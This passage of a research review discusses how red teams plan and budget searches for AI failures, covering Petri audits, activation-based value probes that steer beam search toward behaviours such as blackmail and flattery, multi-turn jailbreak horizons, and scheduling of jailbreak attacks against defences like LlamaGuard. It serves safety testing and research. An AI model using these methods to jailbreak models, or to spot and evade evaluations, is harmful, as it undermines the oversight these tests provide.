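The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilots took to respond to the system's advice, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other.

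This comparison shows that it helps to use the results of earlier runs to direct the search. It doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead, because it didn't include a greedy search.

The same method can compare two systems. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the program when only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 encounters for each of the two cases and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. A red team could use this method to look for failures that a new version of a model has introduced.

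Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. This limit applies to each failure path separately, not to their combined probability. It holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can settle on a local one. The method also needs accurate models of everyone involved.

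Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to language models. *ASTPrompter* (2024) searches for likely text that leads to toxic output, because earlier methods often produced nonsensical prompts. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to find changes in a scenario, its sensors or the wording of a prompt that make a language-model planner highly uncertain or cause a crash.

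Full tree search is harder to run in a conversation because every step is a real query to the target model. Each two-aircraft search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps, for a total of up to 100,000 steps, but these used only computing time.

### How Petri searches a conversation

*Petri*, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a language model called the auditor to direct the search. A researcher gives the auditor a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor then talks to the target model as the user and simulates the target's environment, including the results of any tools it tries to use. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript afterwards. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions.

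According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Its documentation for *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seed instructions, a default limit of 30 turns and 38 scales for the judge.

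Petri's auditor searches *depth-first*, following one conversation at a time and rolling back when it decides to. That decision implies a judgement of how promising the conversation is, but the auditor never has to express it as a number. Rollback also leaves several branches in one audit, which complicates scoring. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed the rollback tool in its experiments so that each audit had only one branch to score.

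### How a value probe works

Jao and Lampinen replace the auditor's implicit judgement with an explicit estimate of a conversation's value. They train the estimate on records of earlier audits, in which a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. Each record is a tree, because the auditor sometimes tried several messages at the same point in the conversation.

The training value of each point comes from working backwards through the tree. At the end of a branch, the value is just the judge's score. At any earlier point $s$, it is one of two quantities:

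$$V_{\text{exp}}(s) = r(s) + 0.9 \times \text{mean of } V_{\text{exp}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{max}}(s) = r(s) + 0.9 \times \max V_{\text{max}}(s').$$

Here $r(s)$ is the judge's score at that point, and $s'$ runs over the continuations the audit tried. If a reply scored 0.1 and its two continuations have values of 0.2 and 0.8, then $V_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and $V_{\text{max}}$ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Using $V_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that the auditor will carry on as before, while using $V_{\text{max}}$ assumes that it will pick the best continuation.

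The estimate itself comes from inside the target model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. Jao and Lampinen take one layer and average its activations over the latest user message and reply, which gives a single list $h$. The value probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\hat V = w^\top h.$$

Ordinary least-squares regression fits the weights $w$ so that $\hat V$ is close to the training values. The target model does not change. Each behaviour and each model size has its own probe.

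These values only loosely match the goal of the audits. An audit's result was its *peak* score, the highest the judge gave any reply, but the training values add scores up. Four consecutive replies that each score 0.4 have a value of about 1.38, while a single reply that scores 1 and leads to nothing more has a value of 1. A probe could therefore rate a long run of mild misbehaviour above one severe failure. The formula also has no separate input for the number of turns left, which a planner with a fixed turn limit would use.

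### Beam search with four branches

The probe guides a *beam search*, which keeps several versions of the conversation going at once. At each turn:

1. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes two possible next messages for each of four live conversations.
2. The target model replies to all eight.
3. The probe estimates the value of each of the eight extended conversations.
4. The search keeps the best four and drops the others.

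After 12 turns, the target model has written 8 × 12 = 96 replies. A judge then scores every reply, and the highest score is the result of the audit.

Jao and Lampinen tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 18 behaviours, including flattery, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. They ran ten audits for every combination of method, model and behaviour. Besides the two kinds of probe, they tried a beam search that kept four conversations at random and one in which Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, ranked the conversations by how strongly it expected the target to show the behaviour in the coming turns. For comparison, they ran standard Petri audits and stopped each one when it had used as many auditor and target tokens as the matching beam search.

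| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, expected-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Average peak scores with a probe were about 60 to 65 per cent higher than Petri's on the smallest model and about 40 per cent higher on the other two, which gives the overall figure of roughly 50 per cent. The two kinds of probe did about equally well. Jao and Lampinen suggest this may be because the mean and the maximum of only two continuations are usually close.

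### More branches or better choices?

Random choice uses no value estimate, so something else must explain its lead over Petri. The lead, measured behaviour by behaviour, was 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the others. The probes added a further 0.06 to 0.10. All the differences were larger than chance would explain.

Jao and Lampinen attribute beam search's lead to its breadth and its repeated scoring of rival branches. But repeated scoring can't explain why random choice also led, because that version didn't use the scores to decide which conversations to keep. Breadth is a more plausible cause, because the peak score is a maximum and a search that tries several different continuations has more chances of a high one.

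Other differences may have contributed. A Petri auditor decides when to roll back, while an auditor in the beam search only proposes messages, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. The comparison also matched the methods on tokens but not on the number of scored replies. If one method produced more replies, its judge had more chances to give a high score by mistake.

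Differences in how much each method searches have distorted past comparisons. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn testing methods using the same judges and fixed limits on turns and retries. The ranking changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their apparent advantage.

The further gain of 0.06 to 0.10 shows that choosing among branches helps. It is weaker evidence for lookahead, because no version of the search ranked conversations by their present score alone. The value of a point includes the judge's score at that point, so a probe may do well partly by detecting conversations that have already gone wrong. Jao and Lampinen tried only a discount of 0.9. A simple control would settle this by repeating the search with the same probe trained at a discount of zero, which makes the training value equal to the present score.

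Even the random version could have involved planning for later turns, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote every candidate message after reading the conversation and the aim of the audit. The experiment therefore measures how much a value estimate adds to a capable auditor's own planning, which may be less than it would add to a naive auditor's.

### Who can use a value probe?

A value probe needs the target model's activations, so only the model's developer or someone testing a model with public weights can use one. An outside red team that can only send messages would have to rank conversations by their text. Claude Opus did this about as well as the probes, but it needed three calls for each candidate, or 288 per audit. The target model already computes the probe's inputs while writing its reply. Random choice needs neither activations nor extra calls, and it kept most of the gain.

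Well-behaved models are also harder to learn from, because their audits contain few failures. Jao and Lampinen therefore reused audits of the smallest Gemma 3 model. They ran the transcripts through a larger model, collected its activations, and trained a new probe to predict the original scores from them. On the two larger Gemma 3 models, these probes did as well as probes trained on the models' own audits. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, even though the training data included none of that model's own replies.

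This result supports the earlier proposal to train a planner on logs from older models, but only within one model family. Nobody has tested whether a probe's training data transfers to a different family.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than the intended behaviour. In preliminary work, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that did not. They made the matched conversations in four ways. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Two of the probes scored 0.94 on new examples made in the same way as their training data, but only 0.35 and 0.32 on each other's. These probes had learned signs of how the examples were made, such as their length. Training on a mixture of all four kinds worked better.

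### How many turns does a failure need?

If failures usually depended on a long series of earlier messages, a planner would have to look many turns ahead. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of the earlier conversation is still necessary once a test has reached a high score. They took the user's messages up to that point, removed the earliest ones, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies.

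Let $v_j$ be the score that the original conversation reached at turn $j$, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after a replay of only the last $k$ user messages. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of messages that recovers the score:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest drop that still counts as recovery. Dividing by $j$ gives the share of the messages that the replay needed. In the example of the two orders, all three messages are necessary and the share is 1. If a simple question caused the failure on turn 3, that question alone could be enough, for a share of one-third.

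Wei and colleagues applied this measure to two automated systems, X-Teaming, which searches for messages during the conversation, and TROJail, in which a specially trained model writes each message in response to the conversation so far. Both were tested on 200 harmful requests, with up to five turns per conversation. In successful two-turn conversations, the average share was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. With two turns the share can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in 54 per cent of these conversations for X-Teaming and 64 per cent for TROJail. In longer conversations, the average was between about 0.5 and 0.6. A larger run with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn conversations, with an average share of 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

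These figures may be somewhat too low, because replies vary at random and the horizon is defined as the length of the shortest replay that recovers the score. Suppose a five-turn conversation really needs all five messages, but each of the four shorter replays has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the same score by luck. With one attempt at each length, 59 per cent of such conversations would appear to need fewer than five messages. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the replays. They also leave the horizon undefined when no replay recovers the score, so the averages exclude the most fragile conversations.

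Early turns can be useful even when the effective horizon is short. An early message can change how the target model responds later, and the model's reply can show the tester what to ask next. A replay removes only the effect on the target model, because the later messages already contain whatever the tester learned. Wei and colleagues describe this as the difference between recovering an attack and discovering it.

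Experiments on training support the same conclusion. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that an automated tester learned better when rewarded for the final outcome of a conversation than for the immediate result of each turn. Adding signals of progress at each turn to the final reward worked best. TROJail gives every message equal credit for the outcome. Wei and colleagues tried reducing the credit for messages before the effective horizon, and tested this on nine combinations of target model and benchmark. Removing that credit completely improved results in five combinations and worsened them in four, while keeping 10 to 30 per cent of it improved results in all nine, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

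Wei and colleagues also examined TurnGate, a defence that decides at every turn whether to continue or block a conversation. Training normally scores each decision by all the rewards that follow. When they counted only the current turn's reward, the defence worked almost as well, provided they adjusted its blocking threshold afterwards. Without that adjustment, counting rewards over more turns generally worked better.

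These results suggest that a planner within a conversation may need to look only a few turns ahead. They don't contradict the gains in *Value Probes*, since a discount of 0.9 gives most weight to the next few turns, and a score five turns away counts 59 per cent as much as an immediate one. Wei and colleagues also used conversations of at most five turns about harmful requests, while the *Value Probes* audits had 12 turns and covered behaviours such as flattery. A shorter horizon might work as well in those audits, but only comparing several discounts would show it.

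### Why this does not settle the question for a campaign

The audits in *Value Probes* involved no planning across tests. The ten audits of each behaviour were repetitions, and none used another's results. Each audit also had the same limit of 12 turns, so the search involved no choice between extending one scenario and moving on to the next.

The main reason to plan within a conversation doesn't apply between conversations, because separate tests normally start fresh. Describing two orders in one test would not make the assistant confuse them in the next, so the value of planning across tests depends on whether the result of one test helps predict the results of others.

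Learning a value estimate is also harder for a campaign. A single audit supplies up to 96 scored replies, each a training example with a known continuation, while a campaign of 100 audits supplies only one example of how a campaign turns out. The tester can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another message, but can't recover tests already used in a campaign. The campaign's planner therefore has to compare alternatives in simulation, which requires a belief model like the one ENS uses.

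Better search within each conversation can even make a campaign worse. Suppose that a red team can collect 960 replies from the target model and has 80 scenarios, eight of which contain a weakness. A deep search uses 96 replies and has a 0.9 probability of finding a weakness if the scenario contains one. A shallow search uses 12 replies and has a 0.4 probability. The team can search ten randomly chosen scenarios deeply and find 0.9 weaknesses on average, or search all 80 shallowly and find 3.2.

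## How do expensive queries, parallel batches and cheap proxies change the choice?

Planning is worthwhile when the tests it saves would have taken more time and money than the planning itself. The comparisons so far mostly measured the budget in number of tests, assuming that every test takes the same resources and that the tester runs them one at a time. Both assumptions often fail in real campaigns. One test may be a query that costs a cent while another takes an expert's afternoon, and a team in a hurry will run many tests at once.

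### What does one test cost?

Querying the target model is often a small part of the cost. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that 10,000 queries can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5, or about one cent each. Long agent episodes cost more. In *T-MAP* (2026), which tested agents in several simulated environments, most campaigns cost less than $5, but one with long episodes cost $13.67. Changing the target model raised the cost of querying it from $1.47 to $20.51.

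Judging can be cheap, or it can be the largest expense. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), about 211,000 responses from language-model judges cost $288, or 0.14 cents each. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where three judges scored every sample, judging accounted for 54 to 72 per cent of the cost. The search itself can cost even more. One run of *AgenticRed* (2026), which evolves whole red-teaming systems, cost $500 to $1,000 in computing and only about $10 in GPT-5 queries.

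In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that each part of a system used. Their own system has a controller that reorganises a team of language models as they test a target. The table gives millions of tokens per case, with Llama 3.1 70B as the target.

| System | Controller | Writing tests | Target model | Judge | Total | Target queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
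| PAIR | 0 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 2.45 | 18.4 |
| *AgenticRed* | 1.65 | 3.72 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 5.60 | 11.5 |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.65 | 2.52 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 3.35 | 7.6 |

*AgenticRed* sent the target 38 per cent fewer queries than PAIR but used more than twice as many tokens. Counting only queries would make it look more efficient. Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because a token from a leading commercial model costs much more than one from a small open model.

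Counting attempts can mislead in the same way. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that two GPUs produced about 100 attempts per minute with its own method and about two with a rival method. It therefore compares methods at equal compute by counting the tokens generated for each call to the target.

### When does planning pay for itself?

Suppose that a tester wants a certain number of failures. Planning saves money if

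$$c\,(N_{\text{greedy}} - N_{\text{plan}}) \;>\; F + p\,N_{\text{plan}}.$$

- $c$ is the full cost of one test, including the judge and any expert review.
- $N_{\text{greedy}}$ and $N_{\text{plan}}$ are the numbers of tests that each policy needs to find that many failures.
- $F$ is the extra preparation that planning requires, such as calibrating the belief model.
- $p$ is the extra computation for each choice.

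Suppose the greedy policy needs 100 tests, the planner needs 90, and preparation costs $500. Suppose also that each choice takes 30 seconds of computing, which costs about one cent. The planner in *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* needed roughly that long to score 1,000 candidates.

| | One-cent query | $200 episode with expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ten tests saved | $0.10 | $2,000.00 |
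| Computation for 90 choices | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Preparation | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| Net saving | −$500.80 | $1,499.10 |

With one-cent queries, planning would lose money even if the preparation were free, because choosing each test costs as much as running it and the planner would have to cut the number of tests by more than half to come out ahead. The greedy tester could instead spend the $500 preparation cost on 50,000 more queries. With $200 episodes, the cost of computation hardly matters, and a 10 per cent saving covers the preparation once the greedy policy would need more than about 25 tests.

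The saving in tests is the hardest of these numbers to predict. The formula uses the number of tests needed to reach a fixed number of finds, but most active-search experiments measure how many finds are made within a fixed budget. Jiang, Garnett and Moseley (2019) study the fixed-finds problem in *Cost Effective Active Search*. They prove that the best policy is again hard to approximate, but their practical non-myopic policy beat the greedy one in drug and materials searches.

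A tester can reduce the computation needed for planning. Training a policy in advance, which made AR-BED 61 times faster than BED-LLM, reduces $p$ but raises $F$. The tester can also stop replanning once a plan works. Xing and colleagues' controller can lock its current arrangement. When they removed that option, the system used 27 per cent more tokens and its success rate stayed at about 84 per cent.

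### Why a high price is not enough

When each test is expensive, computation costs little by comparison, which favours planning ahead. But a fixed budget then covers fewer tests, which leaves fewer chances to use what the early ones revealed.

The earlier example with two styles of question shows the second effect. Trying the untested style B was worthwhile only with at least eight tests left. A team with $1,000 can afford ten tests at $100 each, so it should try B. If the price rises to $200, the team can afford only five tests, and the greedy policy is best.

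Planning can still help in a short campaign. In the alloy searches, ENS gained about 4 per cent over the greedy policy with 100 tests and about 2 per cent with 900. The benefit depends on whether enough tests remain to exploit a discovery, which depends on how many tests the discovery takes and how many failures it leads to. Planning is most worthwhile when each test is expensive but the team can still run dozens or hundreds of them.

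### What does a team lose by testing in batches?

If an agent episode takes several hours, a team may run 100 at once. This saves time, but the team has to choose all 100 before it sees any results.

The loss can be very large. Suppose one of an assistant's 4,096 documents is faulty, and every question about that document causes a failure. The documents are in a tree of folders 12 levels deep, and each folder divides into two. If a folder contains the faulty document, a diagnostic question about that folder reveals which half the document is in. Otherwise the reply is random. Diagnostic questions never cause failures themselves.

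With 200 tests, a tester who works one at a time asks 12 diagnostic questions, using each reply to choose the next folder to ask about, and then finds a failure with each of the remaining 188 tests. A tester who works in two batches of 100 has to write the first batch without knowing which folders will matter. Covering the top six levels of folders takes 63 questions, and a seventh level would take 64 more, which is more than the batch can hold. At least 32 documents are still candidates after the first batch, so the second finds only two or three failures on average.

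In their 2018 paper, Jiang and colleagues use a similar tree to prove a theorem about the *adaptivity gap*, the ratio between what the best policy finds one test at a time and what the best policy finds in batches. For some search problems with a budget of $T$ tests,

$$\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_1}{\mathrm{OPT}_b} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{b}{\log T},$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}_b$ is the expected number of finds under the best policy with batches of $b$ tests and $C$ is a positive constant. In these problems, doubling the batch size doubles the guaranteed gap. Better planning cannot close it, because both policies are already the best possible. In other problems the ratio is 1 and batching loses nothing, for example when the tests are independent.

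These results come from ten of the drug searches, which used real data. Each search had 500 tests, and the figures are average numbers of active compounds found.

| Batch size | Rounds | Greedy | Non-myopic | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 300.8 | 12% |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 288.8 | 12% |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 281.4 | 17% |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 263.5 | 27% |

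Moving from single tests to batches of 100 reduced the greedy policy's finds by 23 per cent and the non-myopic policy's by 11 per cent. With batches of 50, the non-myopic policy found more in ten rounds than the greedy policy found in 500. If each round took a day, the search would take ten days instead of more than a year.

A greedy batch contains the 50 or 100 candidates with the highest chances of success. These tend to resemble one another, so many of the tests reveal the same thing. The non-myopic version, *batch-ENS*, builds its batch one test at a time. At each step it adds the test that most increases the expected total number of successes, counting both the batch and the best set of tests for the rest of the budget. A batch of 100 tests has too many possible combinations of results to consider them all, so batch-ENS averages over 32 random samples of them.

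A simpler method picks a test with ordinary ENS, assumes a result, updates the belief model and repeats until the batch is full. With batches of 100, assuming that every test found nothing led to 241.0 finds, while assuming that every test succeeded led to 148.7, far fewer than the greedy policy found. Assuming that a test found nothing lowers the estimated chances of similar candidates and so spreads the batch out, whereas assuming that it succeeded draws the batch toward similar candidates.

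Small batches hurt performance little in this experiment, and the non-myopic policy, ENS, did slightly better with batches of five than with single tests. The best possible sequential policy can never do worse than a batched one, so this result suggests that ENS is not optimal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batches may make ENS explore more. In the meeting-transcript tests described earlier, asking ten questions at a time also did no worse than asking one at a time.

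### Can a cheap check guide an expensive one?

A red team often has a cheap test that roughly predicts what an expensive one will find. For example, it could have an automated judge read an agent episode before paying an expert to review it, or try a prompt on a small model before a large one. *Multifidelity* search plans both kinds of test together.

*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* studies a setting in which $k$ cheap checks can run while one expensive test is in progress. Only finds confirmed by the expensive test count. Its policy, MF-ENS, extends ENS with an extra step:

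1. Take a candidate for the next test, cheap or expensive, and imagine each possible result.
2. List the most promising expensive tests for the rest of the budget, as ENS does.
3. Choose the cheap checks that are most likely to improve this list.
4. Imagine their results, revise the list and add up its probabilities.

The value of a cheap check in step 3 is

$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_L}\big[\max\big(P(y_H = 1 \mid x, y_L) - p_*,\; 0\big)\big],$$

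where $y_L$ is the cheap result, $y_H$ is the expensive one and $p_*$ is the lowest probability on the list. Suppose that $p_*$ is 0.3 and a candidate outside the list has a 0.2 chance of being a real failure. The cheap check has a 0.25 chance of flagging it, which would raise that chance to 0.6. The check is worth 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.075 failures. If a flag could raise the chance only to 0.29, the check would be worth nothing, because the candidate would still not make the list.

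The experiments used the drug and alloy data with simulated cheap checks. The checks missed either 10 or 30 per cent of the real hits, and the same share of their positive results was false. Each search had 300 expensive tests. The simple rule in the table gives the most uncertain candidates a cheap check and the likeliest hits an expensive test.

| Search | Error in cheap check | ENS without cheap checks | Simple rule, $k=5$ | MF-ENS, $k=2$ | MF-ENS, $k=5$ |
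|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, first encoding | 10% | 218 | 237 | 244 | 250 |
| Drugs, first encoding | 30% | 213 | 209 | 226 | 230 |
| Drugs, second encoding | 10% | 197 | 211 | 230 | 243 |
| Drugs, second encoding | 30% | 186 | 202 | 208 | 221 |
| Alloys | 10% | 279 | 287 | 290 | 294 |
| Alloys | 30% | 278 | 280 | 286 | 286 |

With the more accurate proxy and $k=5$, MF-ENS found 5 to 23 per cent more than ENS did without a proxy. In the drug searches, two accurate proxy queries per expensive query helped more than five inaccurate ones. In one case, the simple rule with an inaccurate proxy found slightly less than ENS did without one.

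An automated judge of rare failures may be much less reliable than either simulated check. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of responses were failures and the judge had a 2 per cent false-positive rate, 69 per cent of its flags were false. The simulated errors were also random, while a real judge may repeat the same mistake across a family of similar responses. MF-ENS uses the results so far to estimate a single reliability for the cheap check, so its estimate would not show that the judge was accurate on one family and wrong on another. A red team would need a separate estimate for each family, which requires some expert reviews from every family.

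At 0.14 cents per call, a $200 expert review costs as much as about 147,000 judge calls. But the full price of the cheap check also includes the agent episode that produced the response the judge reads.

### What if the cost depends on the previous test?

Setting up a simulated company for an agent may take a day, while a second test in the same environment takes minutes. The price of a test then depends on which tests came before it. The Bellman equation can include this if the budget is an amount of money, $m$, instead of a number of tests:

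$$V_m(h) = \max_{x:\; c(h,x)\le m} \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,h}\big[\,g(h,x,y) + V_{m-c(h,x)}(h,x,y)\,\big].$$

Here $c(h,x)$ is the price of test $x$ after history $h$, and the value is zero when the tester can't afford any test. A greedy policy that accounts for price tends to stay in the environment it has already paid for, while a planner can pay for a new one if enough money would be left to use it.

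*Neural Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization in Dynamic Cost Settings* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026) introduces LookaHES, a method that plans up to 20 steps ahead in problems of this kind. It avoids exponential growth in the number of possible futures by drawing one complete version of the unknown function from the belief model for each simulated campaign, which fixes all the results in that campaign. A neural network chooses the simulated tests and is trained to find high values at low cost.

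In one experiment, Truong and colleagues compared methods for making a protein glow as brightly as possible by changing one amino acid at a time. The best of the 4,096 possible proteins was 12 changes from the start, and the route to it passed through dimmer ones. Greedy methods stopped at a simulated brightness of about 1.5, while the lookahead method LookaHES reached about 2.7. The researchers built the dip in brightness into the simulation themselves, so the experiment shows that lookahead can get past such a dip but not how often real problems contain one.

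In another experiment, the methods searched a satellite image of Georgia and South Carolina for the brightest lights, moving only a limited distance at each step. On a scale from −1 to 1, LookaHES scored 0.99 and the best greedy methods scored 0.54. An older multi-step planner, which Truong and colleagues had modified to look 20 steps ahead, scored 0.97. Most of the gain therefore came from looking ahead rather than from the neural network.

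LookaHES's advantage over greedy methods depends on the kind of cost. In a difficult 50-dimensional problem with a limit on each step, LookaHES scored 0.74 and the best greedy method scored −0.11. When longer steps were possible but cost more, the best greedy method scored 0.84 and LookaHES 0.71. LookaHES also requires the tester to know the cost of every move in advance, and it retrains its network during the search, which would make little sense if each query cost one cent.

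### How can we compare policies at every budget?

A success rate at one fixed budget can hide the difference between a policy that finds failures early and one that finds more by the end. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measure how long it takes to find the first failure. They tested whether AI agents would help with harmful tasks, using 176 cases with up to ten conversation plans each, and stopped each case once a plan succeeded.

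If $S$ is the number of the first plan that succeeds, the *discovery curve* is $D(s) = P(S \le s)$, the share of cases in which the tester has found a failure by plan $s$. Some cases never produce one. For GPT-5.1, more than half of the English cases ended without a success, and averaging over the rest would have made the model look easier to break than it was. The standard solution comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the curve is

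$$\hat D(s) = 1 - \prod_{k\le s}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases still without a failure before plan $k$ and $d_k$ is the number in which plan $k$ produces the first one. If every case has the same limit, this is just the share of cases with a failure so far. The formula becomes useful when some cases stop early for other reasons, such as a lack of money.

Talokar and colleagues compared target models, and the ranking of the five models was the same however many plans they allowed. The same curves could compare testing policies, where the ranking may well change. In this invented example, a greedy policy and a planner each have five tests per case:

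| Tests so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% | 2.13 |
| Planner | 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 1.90 |

The sum in the last column is a summary score that Talokar and colleagues propose, called *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*. It rewards early success, so the greedy policy scores higher, although the planner has found failures in more cases by the end. The last points on the curves are a better comparison for a team that will certainly run all five tests, while the sum is more useful if the campaign might end early. A team that wants many failures can plot the number found so far, and the horizontal axis can show money instead of tests.

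One greedy campaign gives the whole curve of score against budget, because the greedy policy behaves the same way whatever the budget. A planner with five tests may use the first two to explore, but it would choose differently if it had only two. Its score after two tests of a five-test campaign therefore understates what it could do with a budget of two, so a fair comparison needs a separate set of planner campaigns for each budget.

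Xing and colleagues ran such a comparison with six token budgets, from 2 to 8 million per case, because their controller takes the remaining budget into account. For each system, they found the lowest average token use at which it succeeded in at least 75 per cent of cases. Their system reached that rate with 2.40 million tokens and the next best with 3.30 million. PAIR used the fewest tokens at the largest budget but never reached 75 per cent.

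## What happens when the planner's beliefs about the model are wrong?

A planner with a wrong belief model can find fewer failures than a greedy policy that uses the same model, because the planner also relies on the model's predictions of how future results will change the chances that other tests will find failures.

In the earlier ENS example with three tests left, the planner passed over test A, with a 0.4 chance of producing a failure, for test B, with a 0.2 chance, because a failure on B would raise the chance for two similar tests to 0.8. Suppose that the link is an illusion, and B and its neighbours each have a 0.2 chance whatever happens on the others. If the planner still runs both neighbours after a failure on B, it finds on average

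$$0.2 + 0.2\,(0.2 + 0.2) + 0.8\,(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.84$$

failures, instead of the 1.08 it expected. The greedy policy still finds 1.00. The belief model had the right starting probability for every test, so the planner lost only because it relied on the link.

The loss can be larger when the test results never correct the mistake. In an earlier example, there were 1,000 single questions, each with a 0.01 chance of causing a failure, and 1,000 large families, each with a 0.009 chance of being bad throughout. With 1,000 tests, the planner found about 890 failures and the greedy policy found ten. Now suppose no family is bad. The belief model treats the families as independent, so a clean result in one doesn't change the probability it assigns to the others. The planner tries a new family with every test except the last and finds almost nothing, while the greedy policy still finds ten failures.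 Planning still has the higher expected number of failures if the tester gives the belief model slightly more than a 1% chance of being right, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Step-DAD* that training a policy in advance uses the belief model twice, first to simulate results and then to score how much the policy learned from them. Jiang and colleagues, who developed ENS, also warn that "if the model is wrong, nonmyopia might hurt," and leave the design of a more robust planner as an open problem.

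The experimental evidence is mixed. In Yue and Al Kontar's rollout experiments, looking five steps ahead did worse than choosing greedily, which they attributed to accumulated errors in the belief model. But *Resource-Constrained Adaptive Search and Tracking for Sparse Dynamic Targets* (2014) found that planning can tolerate moderate errors. In its simulations, a sensor searched for a few objects whose signals were weaker than the value used in planning. Every policy did worse than spreading the effort evenly when the true strength was below 45 per cent of that value, and better when it was above. As the mismatch shrank further, the non-myopic policies improved faster than the myopic one. Noise that made an occupied place look empty also harmed the myopic policy's performance more.

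*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that greedy planners can also fail under a wrong model by settling too early on a poor option.

### When old success rates go stale

Results from earlier tests are a natural starting point for a belief model, but a new defence can make them misleading. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an October study, measured this effect with a fixed library of 30 known attacks. For each harmful request, a scheduler put the attacks in order, and the testers tried up to five of them, stopping at the first failure by the target model. The study compared four ways of choosing the order:

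- **Past rates.** The scheduler always starts with the attacks that had succeeded most often on a separate set of requests.
- **Language-model ranking.** GPT-4o reads the past rates, the request and short descriptions of the attacks and the target model, then ranks the attacks.
- **Feedback.** Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and updates them after each request.
- **Ranking with feedback.** The scheduler adjusts GPT-4o's ranking according to the results on earlier requests.

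The table shows the percentage of requests on which GPT-5.2 failed within five attempts, with the percentage for the first attempt in brackets. Backtranslation is meant to reconstruct the intent behind a request. SmoothLLM checks whether responses stay consistent when the prompt changes slightly, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens for harmful content.

| Defence | Past rates | Language-model ranking | Feedback | Ranking with feedback |
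|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 (36.0) | 79.0 (39.0) | 77.6 (43.2) | 79.8 (44.0) |
| Backtranslation | 62.0 (12.0) | 67.0 (31.0) | 62.2 (25.4) | 67.0 (39.0) |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0 (27.0) | 54.0 (27.0) | 54.8 (26.2) | 55.0 (27.6) |
| LlamaGuard | 19.0 (3.0) | 28.0 (5.0) | 25.4 (5.4) | 34.6 (14.0) |

Without a defence, past success rates were still a good guide to which attacks would work, and the other methods added little within five attempts. With LlamaGuard added, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the most successful. The success rate from trying attacks in the old order fell from 77 to 19 per cent.

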